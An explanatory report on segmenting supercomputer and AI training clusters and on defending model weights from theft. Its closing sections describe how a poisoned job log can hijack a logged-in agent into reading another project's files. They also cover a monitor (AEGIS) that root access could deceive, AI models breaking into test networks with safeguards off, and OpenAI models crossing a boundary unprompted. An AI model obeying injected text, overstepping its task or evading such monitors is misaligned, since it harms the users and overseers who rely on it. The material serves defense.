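The draft is stricter than the 2024 guide about administrator access. The guide lets administrators start from the public login nodes and continue through a bastion host, a hardened server that controls access to a protected network. The draft says administrators' paths should not overlap with users' paths. This is an improvement because an intruder with root on a shared login node can record whatever an administrator types there.

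The draft sets looser rules inside the cluster. A user who has passed multifactor login at the entrance may move between nodes without repeating it, but switching to another identity should require a second factor again. An intruder with a researcher's open session could therefore go wherever the researcher can, but would face another check when trying to become an administrator.

### Why isolation inside a cluster is often weak

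These boundaries are easier to draw than to enforce, mostly because operators designed the machines for speed.

The shared file system relies on compute nodes to enforce permissions, so its files are only as safe as the least secure node that can reach them. Guo and colleagues add that a rogue machine attached to the file system could forge traffic on the fast network and perhaps gain privileges in other zones. They also say that sites can't effectively separate administrators of the computing zone from those of the storage that serves it.

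Traffic between nodes is usually unencrypted. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting it "may not be practical at this time" and suggest using private networks that the internet can't reach instead. A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic but does little against an intruder who already controls a compute node, since that node is on the private network too.

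The controllers built into servers can connect zones that the network diagram shows as separate. On many servers, someone with root on the main operating system can reconfigure the controller from inside the machine without the controller's password. An attacker who compromises a compute node may therefore be able to reach the management network without passing through any firewall between the zones.

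Schedulers need broad privileges because they start programs for every user. Slurm clusters commonly use a tool called MUNGE to verify who sent a request, and every node holds the same secret key. An intruder with root on one node can copy that key and sign requests as any user, which is one way to get from control of a single node to control of the whole cluster.

#### Which weaknesses AI clusters share

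Alps, the Swiss machine described earlier, runs AI training on the kind of components NIST had in mind. Schuppli and colleagues report that it has a Slingshot network and two Lustre file systems, and Guo and colleagues list both Slingshot and Lustre as common supercomputer parts. Its GPU monitoring software also runs as root on the nodes and answers requests from ordinary users. A flaw in that software could give a user root access even if the scheduler worked correctly.

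AI companies publish less about their designs than academic centers do. Large training runs depend on fast, direct communication between GPUs, so the companies' internal traffic is probably unencrypted too. Server controllers are standard equipment, and the companies' schedulers, whether Slurm or Kubernetes, have broad permissions.

Storage may differ more, because commercial clouds commonly use object storage, which checks a credential with each request instead of relying on the sending machine's operating system. CSCS plans to add object storage to Alps for datasets and model files. This removes the risk that any attached machine can read everything, but an attacker who steals a training job's credential can still read whatever the job can.

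Kubernetes adds its own boundaries. In the service CSCS is planning, each team gets a namespace, a separate section of the cluster with its own permissions, and the internet can't reach the GPU nodes. These boundaries exist in software, though. Containers on the same node share the core of its operating system, so an attacker who breaks out of one may reach the others. GPU memory also needs to be cleared between jobs, because the next user could otherwise recover data left there. On an AI company's cluster, that data might include part of a model's weights.

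### A path through the four zones

RIKEN hasn't published the settings that the Fugaku intruder combined, so the details of this example are invented. Suppose a center has a public web page that shows how busy its supercomputer is. The web server gets the figures by connecting to a monitoring server in the management zone.

| Step | What the intruder does | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
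| Into the access zone | Uses a wrong setting to run commands on the web server | Publish the page as a plain file on a server outside the cluster |
| Access to management | Follows the web server's connection to the monitoring server | Let the monitoring server send figures out, and block connections coming in |
| Within management | Finds a key on the monitoring server and logs in to the configuration server | Keep administrators' keys off other servers, and require a second factor |
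| Management to computing | Changes a setup script that every compute node runs as root | Require a second administrator to approve changes |
| Computing to storage | Uses root on a compute node to read every user's files | Make the file system refuse special rights to a node's root account, and encrypt each project's files with separate keys |

The five controls on this path probably would not fail independently, so the path is more likely to succeed than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If each control failed one time in five, independently of the others, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). In practice, the same few people may configure all the servers with the same tools, and one wrong assumption could weaken several controls. Fugaku's breach, which came from a combination of settings, fits this concern.

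The protection in the last row is also weaker than it looks. An intruder with root on a compute node can impersonate any ordinary user there, so taking away root's special rights only forces them to read files one user at a time. Encryption with a separate key for each project protects files better because the intruder also needs the keys, though a key has to be available on a node while the project's job is running.

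At an AI company, the web page might be a dashboard for monitoring training runs, accidentally left open to the internet. An intruder could take the same five steps, and the same controls would apply. But the final step would gain the intruder more, because root on a training cluster's compute node gives direct access to the checkpoints, while root on one at an open center gives access to thousands of home directories of uncertain value.

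An intruder can also reach the checkpoints more directly, without going through the management zone. A training job already has permission to read them, so an intruder who can start a job may not need root or an administrator's key. The ShadowRay attackers exploited Ray's job interface to start programs this way.

| Step | What the intruder does | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Into the access zone | Finds a job dashboard that requires no login | Keep dashboards on the staff network and require a login |
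| Access to computing | Submits a program as a new job | Accept jobs only from named accounts on approved devices |
| Computing to storage | Reads checkpoints with the job's own permissions | Give each job access only to its own run's files |

If a company copied only RIKEN's planned repair, which separates public services from the management network, it would block the first path but leave this one open. For an AI company, the boundary around the checkpoint storage matters at least as much as the boundary around the management network.

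A stricter company could let training jobs write checkpoints but not read them, and have a separate service load the latest checkpoint when a run restarts after a failure. The intruder could still try to copy weights from GPU memory during a run, but would have to take over a node in that run and might get only a fraction of the model from it. A cap on how much data can leave the network in a given time, called an egress limit, would be another barrier.

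The overlay's advice on logging also needs adjusting for this path. In the draft, Guo and colleagues rank the management zone first for logging, then the access zone, then storage and computing. This order makes sense at a center where control of the machine is the greatest danger and detailed logs from every node would slow the machine down. But the intruder on the shorter path never enters the management zone. An AI company should log every read of its checkpoints in detail, which is far less work than logging all activity on its storage.

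### Where an AI company has the easier task

An open center has to put a login node on the internet because its users work elsewhere. An AI company can put the whole access zone behind its staff network, so an outsider who finds a flaw in the login software can't connect to that software without first getting into the staff network.

Open centers also have to exchange large amounts of data with outsiders, so too many restrictions on outside connections would defeat the purpose of a shared research machine. Before the breach, RIKEN had been making Fugaku more open to outside researchers, including by supporting data exchange over the network, according to 凤凰网.

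Firewalls are a particular problem for these transfers. Guo and colleagues say that centers often put their data transfer nodes in a "Science DMZ", a part of the network designed for large transfers, instead of behind an ordinary firewall. The reason is that an overloaded firewall may drop a few packets, the small pieces in which data travels. TCP, the protocol that carries most such transfers, slows down when it loses packets. For its classic version, a standard approximation of the highest speed is

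speed ≈ 1.2 × *S* / (*T* × √*p*)

where *S* is the packet size, *T* is the time for a signal to travel there and back, and *p* is the share of packets lost. With packets of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of 100 milliseconds between continents and one packet lost in 10,000, the limit is about 14 megabits per second. A terabyte would take six and a half days, even on a link that could carry it in minutes.

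With the same losses inside a data center, where a round trip might take 0.1 milliseconds, the limit would be a thousand times higher. Newer versions of TCP cope better with lost packets, so these figures exaggerate the problem on a modern network. Even so, the difference explains why a research center may have to trade speed against inspection at its outer boundary, and why a company that mostly moves data between its own nearby machines has less need to.

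A company can also cut its training nodes off from the internet. CSCS gives Alps users internet access because researchers need to fetch software and data from many places. A company could instead bring in approved software and datasets through one internal server and require its researchers to use it, though they might complain about the delay.

### Where an AI company has the harder task

At an open center, the scheduler can confine an intruder to the nodes of one job. Schuppli and colleagues give a sample script that requests 64 nodes with a total of 256 GPUs, about 2.4 percent of the 10,752 on Alps. If the center separates jobs properly, an intruder who takes over that job shouldn't be able to reach the rest of the machine.

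A company may give an entire cluster to one training run. All the nodes then belong to the same job and must communicate with one another, so a boundary between jobs offers no protection. The company can still separate the run from storage and management, but the nodes in the run form the cluster's largest zone, and no boundaries divide them.

Once a company releases a model, it has to copy the weights to servers that answer customers' requests. These servers process text from strangers, which a training cluster doesn't have to do. In one sensible arrangement, planned by CSCS, the website where people type their questions runs on ordinary virtual machines, while the model runs on GPU nodes hidden from the internet. An intruder who took over the website could question the model but would need another way in to copy its files.

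The company has to get that arrangement right at every site, including cloud providers' sites, because a thief can choose the worst-protected copy of a model. Strict segmentation of the training cluster therefore protects unreleased models more than those the company already runs in many data centers.

Constant software change makes the boundaries harder to maintain. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues suggest checking at least once a year that each zone runs only the functions it needs, and perhaps every quarter for the access and management zones. Researchers at an AI company could set up a new dashboard and forget about it between quarterly checks. Some software also changes too slowly, because administrators may have to leave a known flaw unpatched until a long training run can stop.

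CSCS plans to keep the configuration of its Kubernetes service in Git, which records every version of a set of files, and to have software apply changes to the machines. Administrators can then see who changed a setting and quickly undo it. But this moves some of the risk to the repository, because anyone who can alter those files without a second person's approval can change the cluster without logging in to its management zone. The repository therefore needs the same protection as the management servers, even if it sits on an ordinary office network.

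### Does segmentation cost too much speed?

The main objection to separating networks is that it can slow down a supercomputer, which is built to be fast. Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their research. The objection is even stronger for AI training, where one slow link can delay the whole run.

How much network controls slow a cluster depends on which traffic they touch. The Spectre and Meltdown patches are evidence that isolation can reduce performance, since they slowed machines by restoring the separation between programs on the same processor. But the patches affected work inside the processor, so their slowdown is not a measure of how much dividing a network would slow it.

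Most of the controls in the two tables don't affect the fast network. Moving a status page to another server, blocking connections into the management zone and asking an administrator for a second factor don't delay messages between GPUs, so training speed is not a good reason to reject them. They do require staff time and some extra equipment.

Controls on storage affect training a little more. If a run writes a 10-terabyte checkpoint every half hour at 1 terabyte per second, a speed that Guo and colleagues say large file systems can reach, each write takes 10 seconds. If encryption halved that speed, each write would take 10 seconds longer, adding about 0.6 percent to the running time. Many users of Alps already write checkpoints in the background while training continues, which would avoid part of the delay. Some would remain, because CSCS saw training slow briefly during these writes.

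The objection is strongest for traffic between GPUs. If a run spends 20 percent of its time waiting for this traffic, and encryption makes the traffic take 15 percent longer, the run takes 3 percent longer (0.20 × 0.15). On 10,000 rented A100s, at the $840,000 a day estimated earlier, the extra time would cost about $25,000 a day, or $9.2 million a year. If the traffic took 40 percent longer, the yearly cost would be about $24.5 million.

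The 15 and 40 percent figures come from the processor patches and could be far from the real slowdowns on a particular network, but they give a rough sense of when encryption would be worth buying. For a model worth $200 million to its owner, encryption that slowed the cluster by 15 percent would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of theft by 4.6 percentage points. At a 40 percent slowdown, it would have to cut the chance by about 12 points. That is a lot to expect from encryption between GPUs, since an intruder with root on a node can often read the data before the node encrypts it. A company would probably do better to spend the money on securing its storage and administrator logins first.

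Guo and colleagues advise operators to measure the slowdown on their own machines and to set different rules for different kinds of node. They also recommend designing security in from the start, because tools added later tend to slow a system down more. For large data flows, the draft overlay suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original can continue at almost full speed. With this method, an alarm may come only after some of the data has left.

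## How does copying model weights out differ from past supercomputer thefts?

File size and connection speed affect how much data an intruder can copy out before an alarm goes off, but they mattered little in most recorded intrusions. A private SSH key takes up a few kilobytes, and a cryptocurrency miner downloads one program and then exchanges short messages with other machines. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and copying them out can take long enough for someone to stop the transfer.

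### Size and speed

The shortest possible time to copy a file is

time = size / bandwidth

with the size in bits (eight to a byte) and the bandwidth in bits per second.

The unconfirmed Tianjin claim is that ten petabytes were copied in six months. That is an average of about 5 gigabits per second, which a large research center could certainly send. According to Yee's report for CNN, nobody noticed the alleged copying at the time.

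A 2-terabyte file of weights (an illustrative size) would take about 53 minutes to copy out at 5 gigabits per second, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

| What leaves | At 5 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 SSH keys, at 3 kilobytes each | 2 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
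| 2 terabytes of weights | 53 minutes | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 10 petabytes, as claimed for Tianjin | 6 months | 25 years | 250 years |

Even a fairly generous limit on outbound transfer speed can delay the theft of model weights for days, because the files are so large. No limit that still let researchers work would have prevented the theft of the Fugaku keys, which were small.

The alleged attacker avoided detection by sending only a small amount of data through each hijacked machine, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. If 100 machines had shared the work equally, each would have sent 50 megabits per second, which might not look odd on any one machine. The total leaving the center would still have been 5 gigabits per second, so an operator looking for this kind of theft has to add up the traffic from all the machines.

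### Whose large transfers are normal?

Research centers routinely send large files to other institutions. A climate group may run a simulation in one country and analyze the results in another, and its data can easily be larger than a frontier model's weights. The centers built Science DMZs for such transfers. On a 100-gigabit link, the flow claimed for Tianjin would use 5 percent of the capacity. Staff who investigated every transfer of that size would spend much of their day checking legitimate research traffic.

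Most of an AI company's large data transfers enter its network or stay inside it. Training data arrives from elsewhere, and checkpoints go to nearby storage. Customers mainly receive text, which takes up little space.

The company does have to copy the finished model to every data center that will serve it. Each of these transfers is as large as a theft of the same file, but it goes to one of a few known destinations at a time the company chooses. Security staff can approve each one in advance and treat any other outgoing transfer of that size as an emergency.

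### Egress limits

A limit on outbound data uses this difference to protect weights. The company needs to place the limit at the boundary of the environment that stores the weights, because a limit on the office internet connection would do nothing if the cluster has its own outbound connection. The limit also has to run on equipment outside the weight servers, or an intruder with root access to one of them could remove it.

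In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outbound bandwidth from the secure environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block a flow that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes the limits among more than 100 new security controls and describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the rest. Anthropic hoped eventually to set them so low that an intruder who had already taken over much of its network would still find it very hard to copy the weights out unnoticed.

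To introduce the limits, Anthropic also had to find out which of its systems were sending data out, and why. Learning this may have been worth the effort even before the limits were low enough to stop a theft. Anthropic added that it might one day have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again listed egress limits, this time alongside a control that keeps weights from being written to cloud storage outside its perimeter. The second control covers a gap in the first, because a cloud provider's storage service can copy a file from one customer's account to another's without the file passing the point where the first customer measures its traffic.

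Anthropic's list of controls still included the limits on outbound data in August 2026. ai.rud.is notes that the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying the six. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A default block stops connections to any destination the company hasn't approved, and the limits restrict how much data can go to approved ones.

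The 2025 report gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying the weights out would take. Anthropic also says it doesn't expect its program to stop a state that specifically targets the company.

#### Normal output sets a floor

A company can cut a training cluster off from outside networks almost completely, but a server that answers customers has to send the answers out. Any cap on that server's outbound data can't be lower than the traffic customers generate.

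For text, this floor on outbound bandwidth is low. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or an average of 56 megabits per second, which a good home connection could carry.

A thief who used that entire allowance could copy 2 terabytes in 3.3 days, but customers would stop getting answers, and somebody would notice. Using a tenth of the allowance, the thief would need 33 days. If the company had split its traffic evenly over ten sites, each with its own cap, a thief using a tenth of one site's allowance would need 333 days. These times are shorter now, because people use AI much more than in 2024 and the caps must be high enough to let all legitimate output through.

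Images, sound and video raise the lowest workable cap on outgoing data much further. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of text a day receives 30 kilobytes, while a single image adds 1.5 megabytes, 50 times as much, and half an hour of video adds over a gigabyte. They therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, sound and video, so that the server with the model's weights sends out only text and its cap can stay low. They also mention a proposal by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to compress the model's answers before they leave, which would allow an even lower cap for text.

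### Compressing the weights

Thieves can also use compression. Brown and colleagues asked how small a stolen model could be made if the thief didn't need to run it in compressed form. Companies already compress models for everyday use, but they have to keep them fast. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later by training it further on their own machines.

The study assumes that an attacker has already taken over a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights there. It doesn't consider how the attacker got in. The attacker can't carry the weights out on a physical device. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic and lets through only normal-looking answers, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside answers sent to accounts they control.

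#### How much quality does the thief lose?

Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models, repaired them with further training, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
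| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The smaller model's results come close to supporting the 16-fold figure, but the larger model's don't, because it lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. More repair training might have recovered some of that loss, since the larger model got only 50 million tokens of it, against 1 billion for the smaller one.

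The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. It comes from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits each. Limited computing resources prevented a full evaluation, so nobody knows how well that copy would answer questions. MMLU is also a limited test of the abilities a thief would want from a 2026 model, such as working through a long programming task.

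How much compression shrinks the weights also depends on their size when stolen. According to the paper, companies commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their full size. Compressing a copy that already uses 4 bits per weight to 1.15 bits would shrink it about 3.5-fold, compared with 14-fold for a full-size copy.

Still, the results are a good reason not to base an egress limit on the file's full size. Even the 5-fold reduction, which lowered the larger model's score by 5 points, would cut an 18.5-day copy to under four days.

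#### How much time does the thief save?

Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days a theft would take as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* is the output each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to a tenth, and 32-fold compression. With the upper values, the formula gives these times:

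| What each user receives per day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The study then assumes that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, so the attacker's chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is (1 − 0.001)^*T*. For a text-only service, compressing the model raises that chance from 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

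That detection rate is a guess, and the text-only result depends heavily on it. At 1 percent a day, the chance of finishing the compressed copy falls from 83 to 15 percent. The paper acknowledges that its formula ignores two things that would help the defender. A busier attacker is easier to notice, and compressing the weights takes computing power on the compromised server. The 32-fold figure also exceeds the 28-fold compression at which the smaller model lost 8 points.

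Delay makes the stolen weights less valuable even if nobody detects the theft. If the cost of training an equally good model halves every eight months, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, that cost falls by about 40 percent during a 188-day copy.

#### Three defenses inside the model

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights. Their first method was to train a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, far too little to offset a 14-fold saving.

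The second defense rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The paper reports that an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement. A single layer was easy to recover, although recovering the whole model at once was much harder. The defense may slow a thief down, but the paper concludes that it isn't enough by itself.

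They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on an A100, and the full record was still readable after a short round of further training. They didn't test deliberate removal. Compression as severe as theirs would change the weights a good deal, and the mark might not survive it.

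A watermark can't stop the copying, and the owner can read it only after getting hold of the stolen weights. That could happen if someone posted the model online or offered it for sale, but not if a government ran the model only on its own machines.

### Hiding weights in accelerator memory

An egress limit on the server's network connection also does not stop a thief who reads the weights directly from the hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses this problem for companies that run models on rented machines. It considers an attacker who might use another computer in the same data center, a neighboring GPU, or a device attached to PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its GPUs.

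An attacker who reads a GPU's memory or PCIe traffic gets raw bytes with no record of which parts of the model they belong to. This is usually little obstacle, because standard software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order. To make reconstruction harder, CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order, scatters their pieces around the GPU's memory, and fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic. The software serving the model keeps a record of where each piece is, so it can still find them all.

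Jain and colleagues tested the protection on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but they couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time when it was on. They also emulated an attack that monitors PCIe traffic to steal a small classifier. The protection reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, roughly what guessing would achieve.

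| What they measured | Result with CloakLM |
|---|---|
| Speed of answering, between shuffles | No measurable slowdown |
| Shuffling the memory | About 1.5 seconds per GPU |
| Extra time to load a model | 9 seconds for 8 billion weights, 35 seconds for 30 billion |
| Reading out 48 gigabytes over PCIe | Over 8 minutes, up from about 45 seconds |

Shuffling once at startup is enough to protect against a single memory dump, while repeated shuffling protects against someone who keeps watching. Shuffling once every 1,000 or more steps of the model's work had a negligible effect on speed, but more frequent shuffling slowed the service.

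CloakLM costs little, which makes it attractive to anyone renting GPUs. But the eight-hour test is weak evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who can spend months on the puzzle, and Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft more expensive. They also assume that the computer running the model is secure. An intruder with root on that computer could read the map along with the weights, and intruders have repeatedly gained this kind of access at research centers. CloakLM also wouldn't have stopped the attacker in the compression study, and it doesn't cover training, so it can't protect an unfinished model.

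### Which detection habits help?

Research centers have learned to look for programs that use too much computing power. This works reasonably well against cryptocurrency miners, who need the processors for weeks. But reading a file and sending it out slowly uses hardly any computing power, so GPU load could look normal throughout a theft of weights. Monitoring the load might help if the thief compresses the model on the server first, although Brown and colleagues point out that a careful attacker could do this in small pieces to keep the load down.

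Warnings from other sites are also less useful against weight theft. In 2020, European centers found misuse within days of one another, and each announcement gave the others a reason to check their logs. But someone who wants one company's model may never attack a second site, and if they developed their method for that company alone, there may be no earlier victim to issue a warning.

Checking for unusual logins carries over better, since it can reveal an intruder before the copying starts. Decoys, such as a fake weight file that no employee has a reason to open, can do the same. A decoy triggers an alarm when someone touches it, so a thief can't avoid the alarm by moving data slowly. Anthropic lists decoy systems among its monitoring measures.

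Monitoring outbound traffic is the most useful of the centers' practices, provided the connection is slow enough that staff can notice a theft before the copying finishes. At Fugaku, a contractor noticed suspicious traffic about two days after the earliest known activity. In two days, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model 54 times at 5 gigabits per second, but only 11 percent of it at 10 megabits per second. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

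If the thief could compress the model 14-fold, as in the study's smaller test, the copy would finish in 32 hours and the contractor's warning would come too late. To make the compressed copy take a month, the company would need a cap of about 0.44 megabits per second. That seems feasible for a training cluster with no customers, but much harder for a busy public service, whose ordinary answers need more bandwidth.

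An alarm that reacts only to sudden bursts of outgoing data will miss a thief who stays below its threshold, so a company should also add up everything that leaves the weight servers over weeks and compare the total with the size of the answers it meant to send. A thief who hides data inside those answers could still pass this check, because the totals would match. Brown and colleagues cite research on inference verification, which makes it harder to hide data in a model's output.

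A company can also shut off the connection with less disruption. When RIKEN blocked outside access to Fugaku, thousands of researchers lost use of the machine. A company could usually cut off a training cluster's outbound traffic without stopping the run, so its staff can act on a weak suspicion.

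## What changes when AI agents hold credentials or carry out the intrusion?

An AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, often works under a real user's login, so its activity may look like the user's own. Even a company willing to cut off connections on weak suspicion may then see nothing to suspect. AI can play a part in a break-in in three ways. An agent may follow instructions that an attacker hid in a file, or an outside attacker may use AI to find a way in. A company's own model may also cross a boundary without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

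### An agent misled while logged in

Researchers already use AI agents for routine cluster work. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) mentions a system of agents that built and repaired more than 200 software packages. Aalto Scientific Computing in Finland has published guidance on running coding agents on its Triton cluster, including a warning about prompt injection.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Language models don't reliably distinguish the material they are working on from the instructions they should follow. An agent that diagnoses failed jobs has to read their logs, so anyone who can influence what a log contains can try to instruct the agent.

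In Li's example, a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed, and a poisoned log leads the agent to read project B's files. The researcher is allowed to open those files, so the file system lets the agent open them too. The attacker has not stolen a key, gained root or exploited a software flaw. Li calls this agent a "hijacked authorized agent". The agent has gone beyond its task, but the cluster has no record of what the task was.

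Ordinary login checks, such as a hardware key or a one-day certificate, miss this because they verify only that the researcher is who she claims to be, and she did start the agent. The Berkeley intruder who took over an open session in 2010 exploited the same gap, but first needed root access on another machine.

Action logs and network monitoring have similar limits. A log of the agent's actions doesn't show whether the researcher's request or the poisoned text led to them. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection to the language model's provider. The agent needs that connection to work, but the same connection can also carry stolen files.

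Shared storage makes the problem worse at a research center because an attacker can leave text in a results file or scratch folder that an agent may read weeks later. Li also lists tool descriptions and messages from other agents as possible sources of such text.

Li's July paper is a research agenda that reports no attack success rates and doesn't test any particular model. TaskBound, a benchmark meant to supply such measurements, is still in development. Li argues convincingly that existing controls would overlook a hijacked agent, but it is still unknown how often poisoned text would hijack one on a cluster.

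#### Checking behavior as well as identity

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defense called AEGIS in November. Attestation usually means that a computer proves its software is unaltered. AEGIS applies the idea to an agent's actions.

Each agent gets a profile that lists the folders it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job ID, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

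A monitor on each compute node then records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads, because two agents could split a theft between them. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its shared storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

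Li and colleagues built four kinds of attack and ran each three times on a single 256-core node. The AEGIS defense detected all of them, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was half the reporting interval because the attacks began midway through it. On recordings of the same attacks, three simpler defenses each caught two of the four, and a tool that analyzed each agent separately caught none.

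The verifier used less than 0.055 percent of the processor's time. In tests that only opened or read files, recording made those operations take 24 and 28 percent longer. In a separate controlled study of more ordinary workloads, the overhead ranged from 0.33 percent for jobs that mostly calculate to 3.87 percent for jobs that mostly read and write.

These are promising results for a prototype, but the same people designed the attacks and the defense, and nobody tried to steal data while staying inside the profile. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but a system that wrongly flagged 7 percent of actions would still match that result about one time in twenty (0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05). Agents on a busy cluster might take thousands of actions an hour, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms.

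The half-second delay matters more for small files such as SSH keys than for model weights. At 10 megabits per second, an agent could send about 200 keys in that time, but only 0.6 megabytes of a 2-terabyte model. AEGIS also needs time to stop the job after detecting a violation, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the node's operating system. An intruder with root could feed it false readings, as the miners did with NVIDIA's monitoring library.

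The old advice about credentials does little against a hijacked agent, since the login is genuine. Segmentation still works if the operator limits the agent's access to what its task requires. If the agent in Li's example had its own account with access only to project A, it could not reach project B even after reading the poisoned log. Similarly, an engineer's agent that reads training logs at an AI company does not need access to checkpoints. An AI company that runs its agents on its own models also has an advantage over a university, because it can keep the agents' traffic inside its network and close the outside channel altogether.

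### An outside attacker using AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest network so far in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

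| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no planted route to compromise. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had achieved the best result on a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

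Some of the conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. The extra access is perhaps the most realistic of these conditions, because a real attacker may begin with a stolen login.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A model working at that speed might set off alarms that a patient human would avoid, but alarms only help if somebody responds in time. At Fugaku, detection took about two days, and the median run of either Astra model would have finished by then.

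Attackers have also used AI against real targets. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a state-linked operation that Anthropic uncovered, in which people set the objectives and Claude did much of the rest, including lateral movement and data collection. The operation looked to Anthropic like thousands of small, plausible security tasks.

#### What cheap skill does to a forecast

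RAND's classes are based on the assumption that skill takes money and time to acquire. An OC1 attacker, such as a hobbyist, could pay for five of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs, even though hobbyists don't normally get through a hardened network on their own. The $168 covers only the use of the model, so an attacker would still need a model without safeguards and a plan for whatever they stole. Even so, an attacker's budget is now a much less reliable guide to what they can do.

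Most forecasts from the supercomputer record are based on attackers who had modest skills and stopped when their stolen keys gave them no further access. Cheap AI could let similar attackers continue past that point. If each attempt costs $10,000, a miner who expects to earn $70,000 from a cluster, as in the earlier estimate, breaks even when one in seven succeeds. At $168 an attempt, one success in about 400 is enough.

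Rare combinations of mistakes also become worth looking for. In the earlier example of a path through five independent controls, all five failed together about once in 3,000 attempts. Sending a skilled human team to 3,000 networks would be too expensive. AI agents could try all of them for about $500,000, at $168 each, which is half of an OC3 attacker's maximum budget.

Attacking many sites helps cryptocurrency miners, people collecting keys, and other attackers who will accept any victim, so it threatens open supercomputing centers more than it threatens one particular AI company. A thief who wants that company's weights can't switch to an easier target. They can retry the same network with little effort, but a control that stopped the first attempt may well stop later ones. Their chances improve mostly when the company makes a new mistake while changing something.

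How soon ordinary attackers get this ability depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and that users can easily bypass the open models' safeguards. If that gap held, an open model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive roughly between March and June 2027. But AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance, so these dates are little more than guesses.

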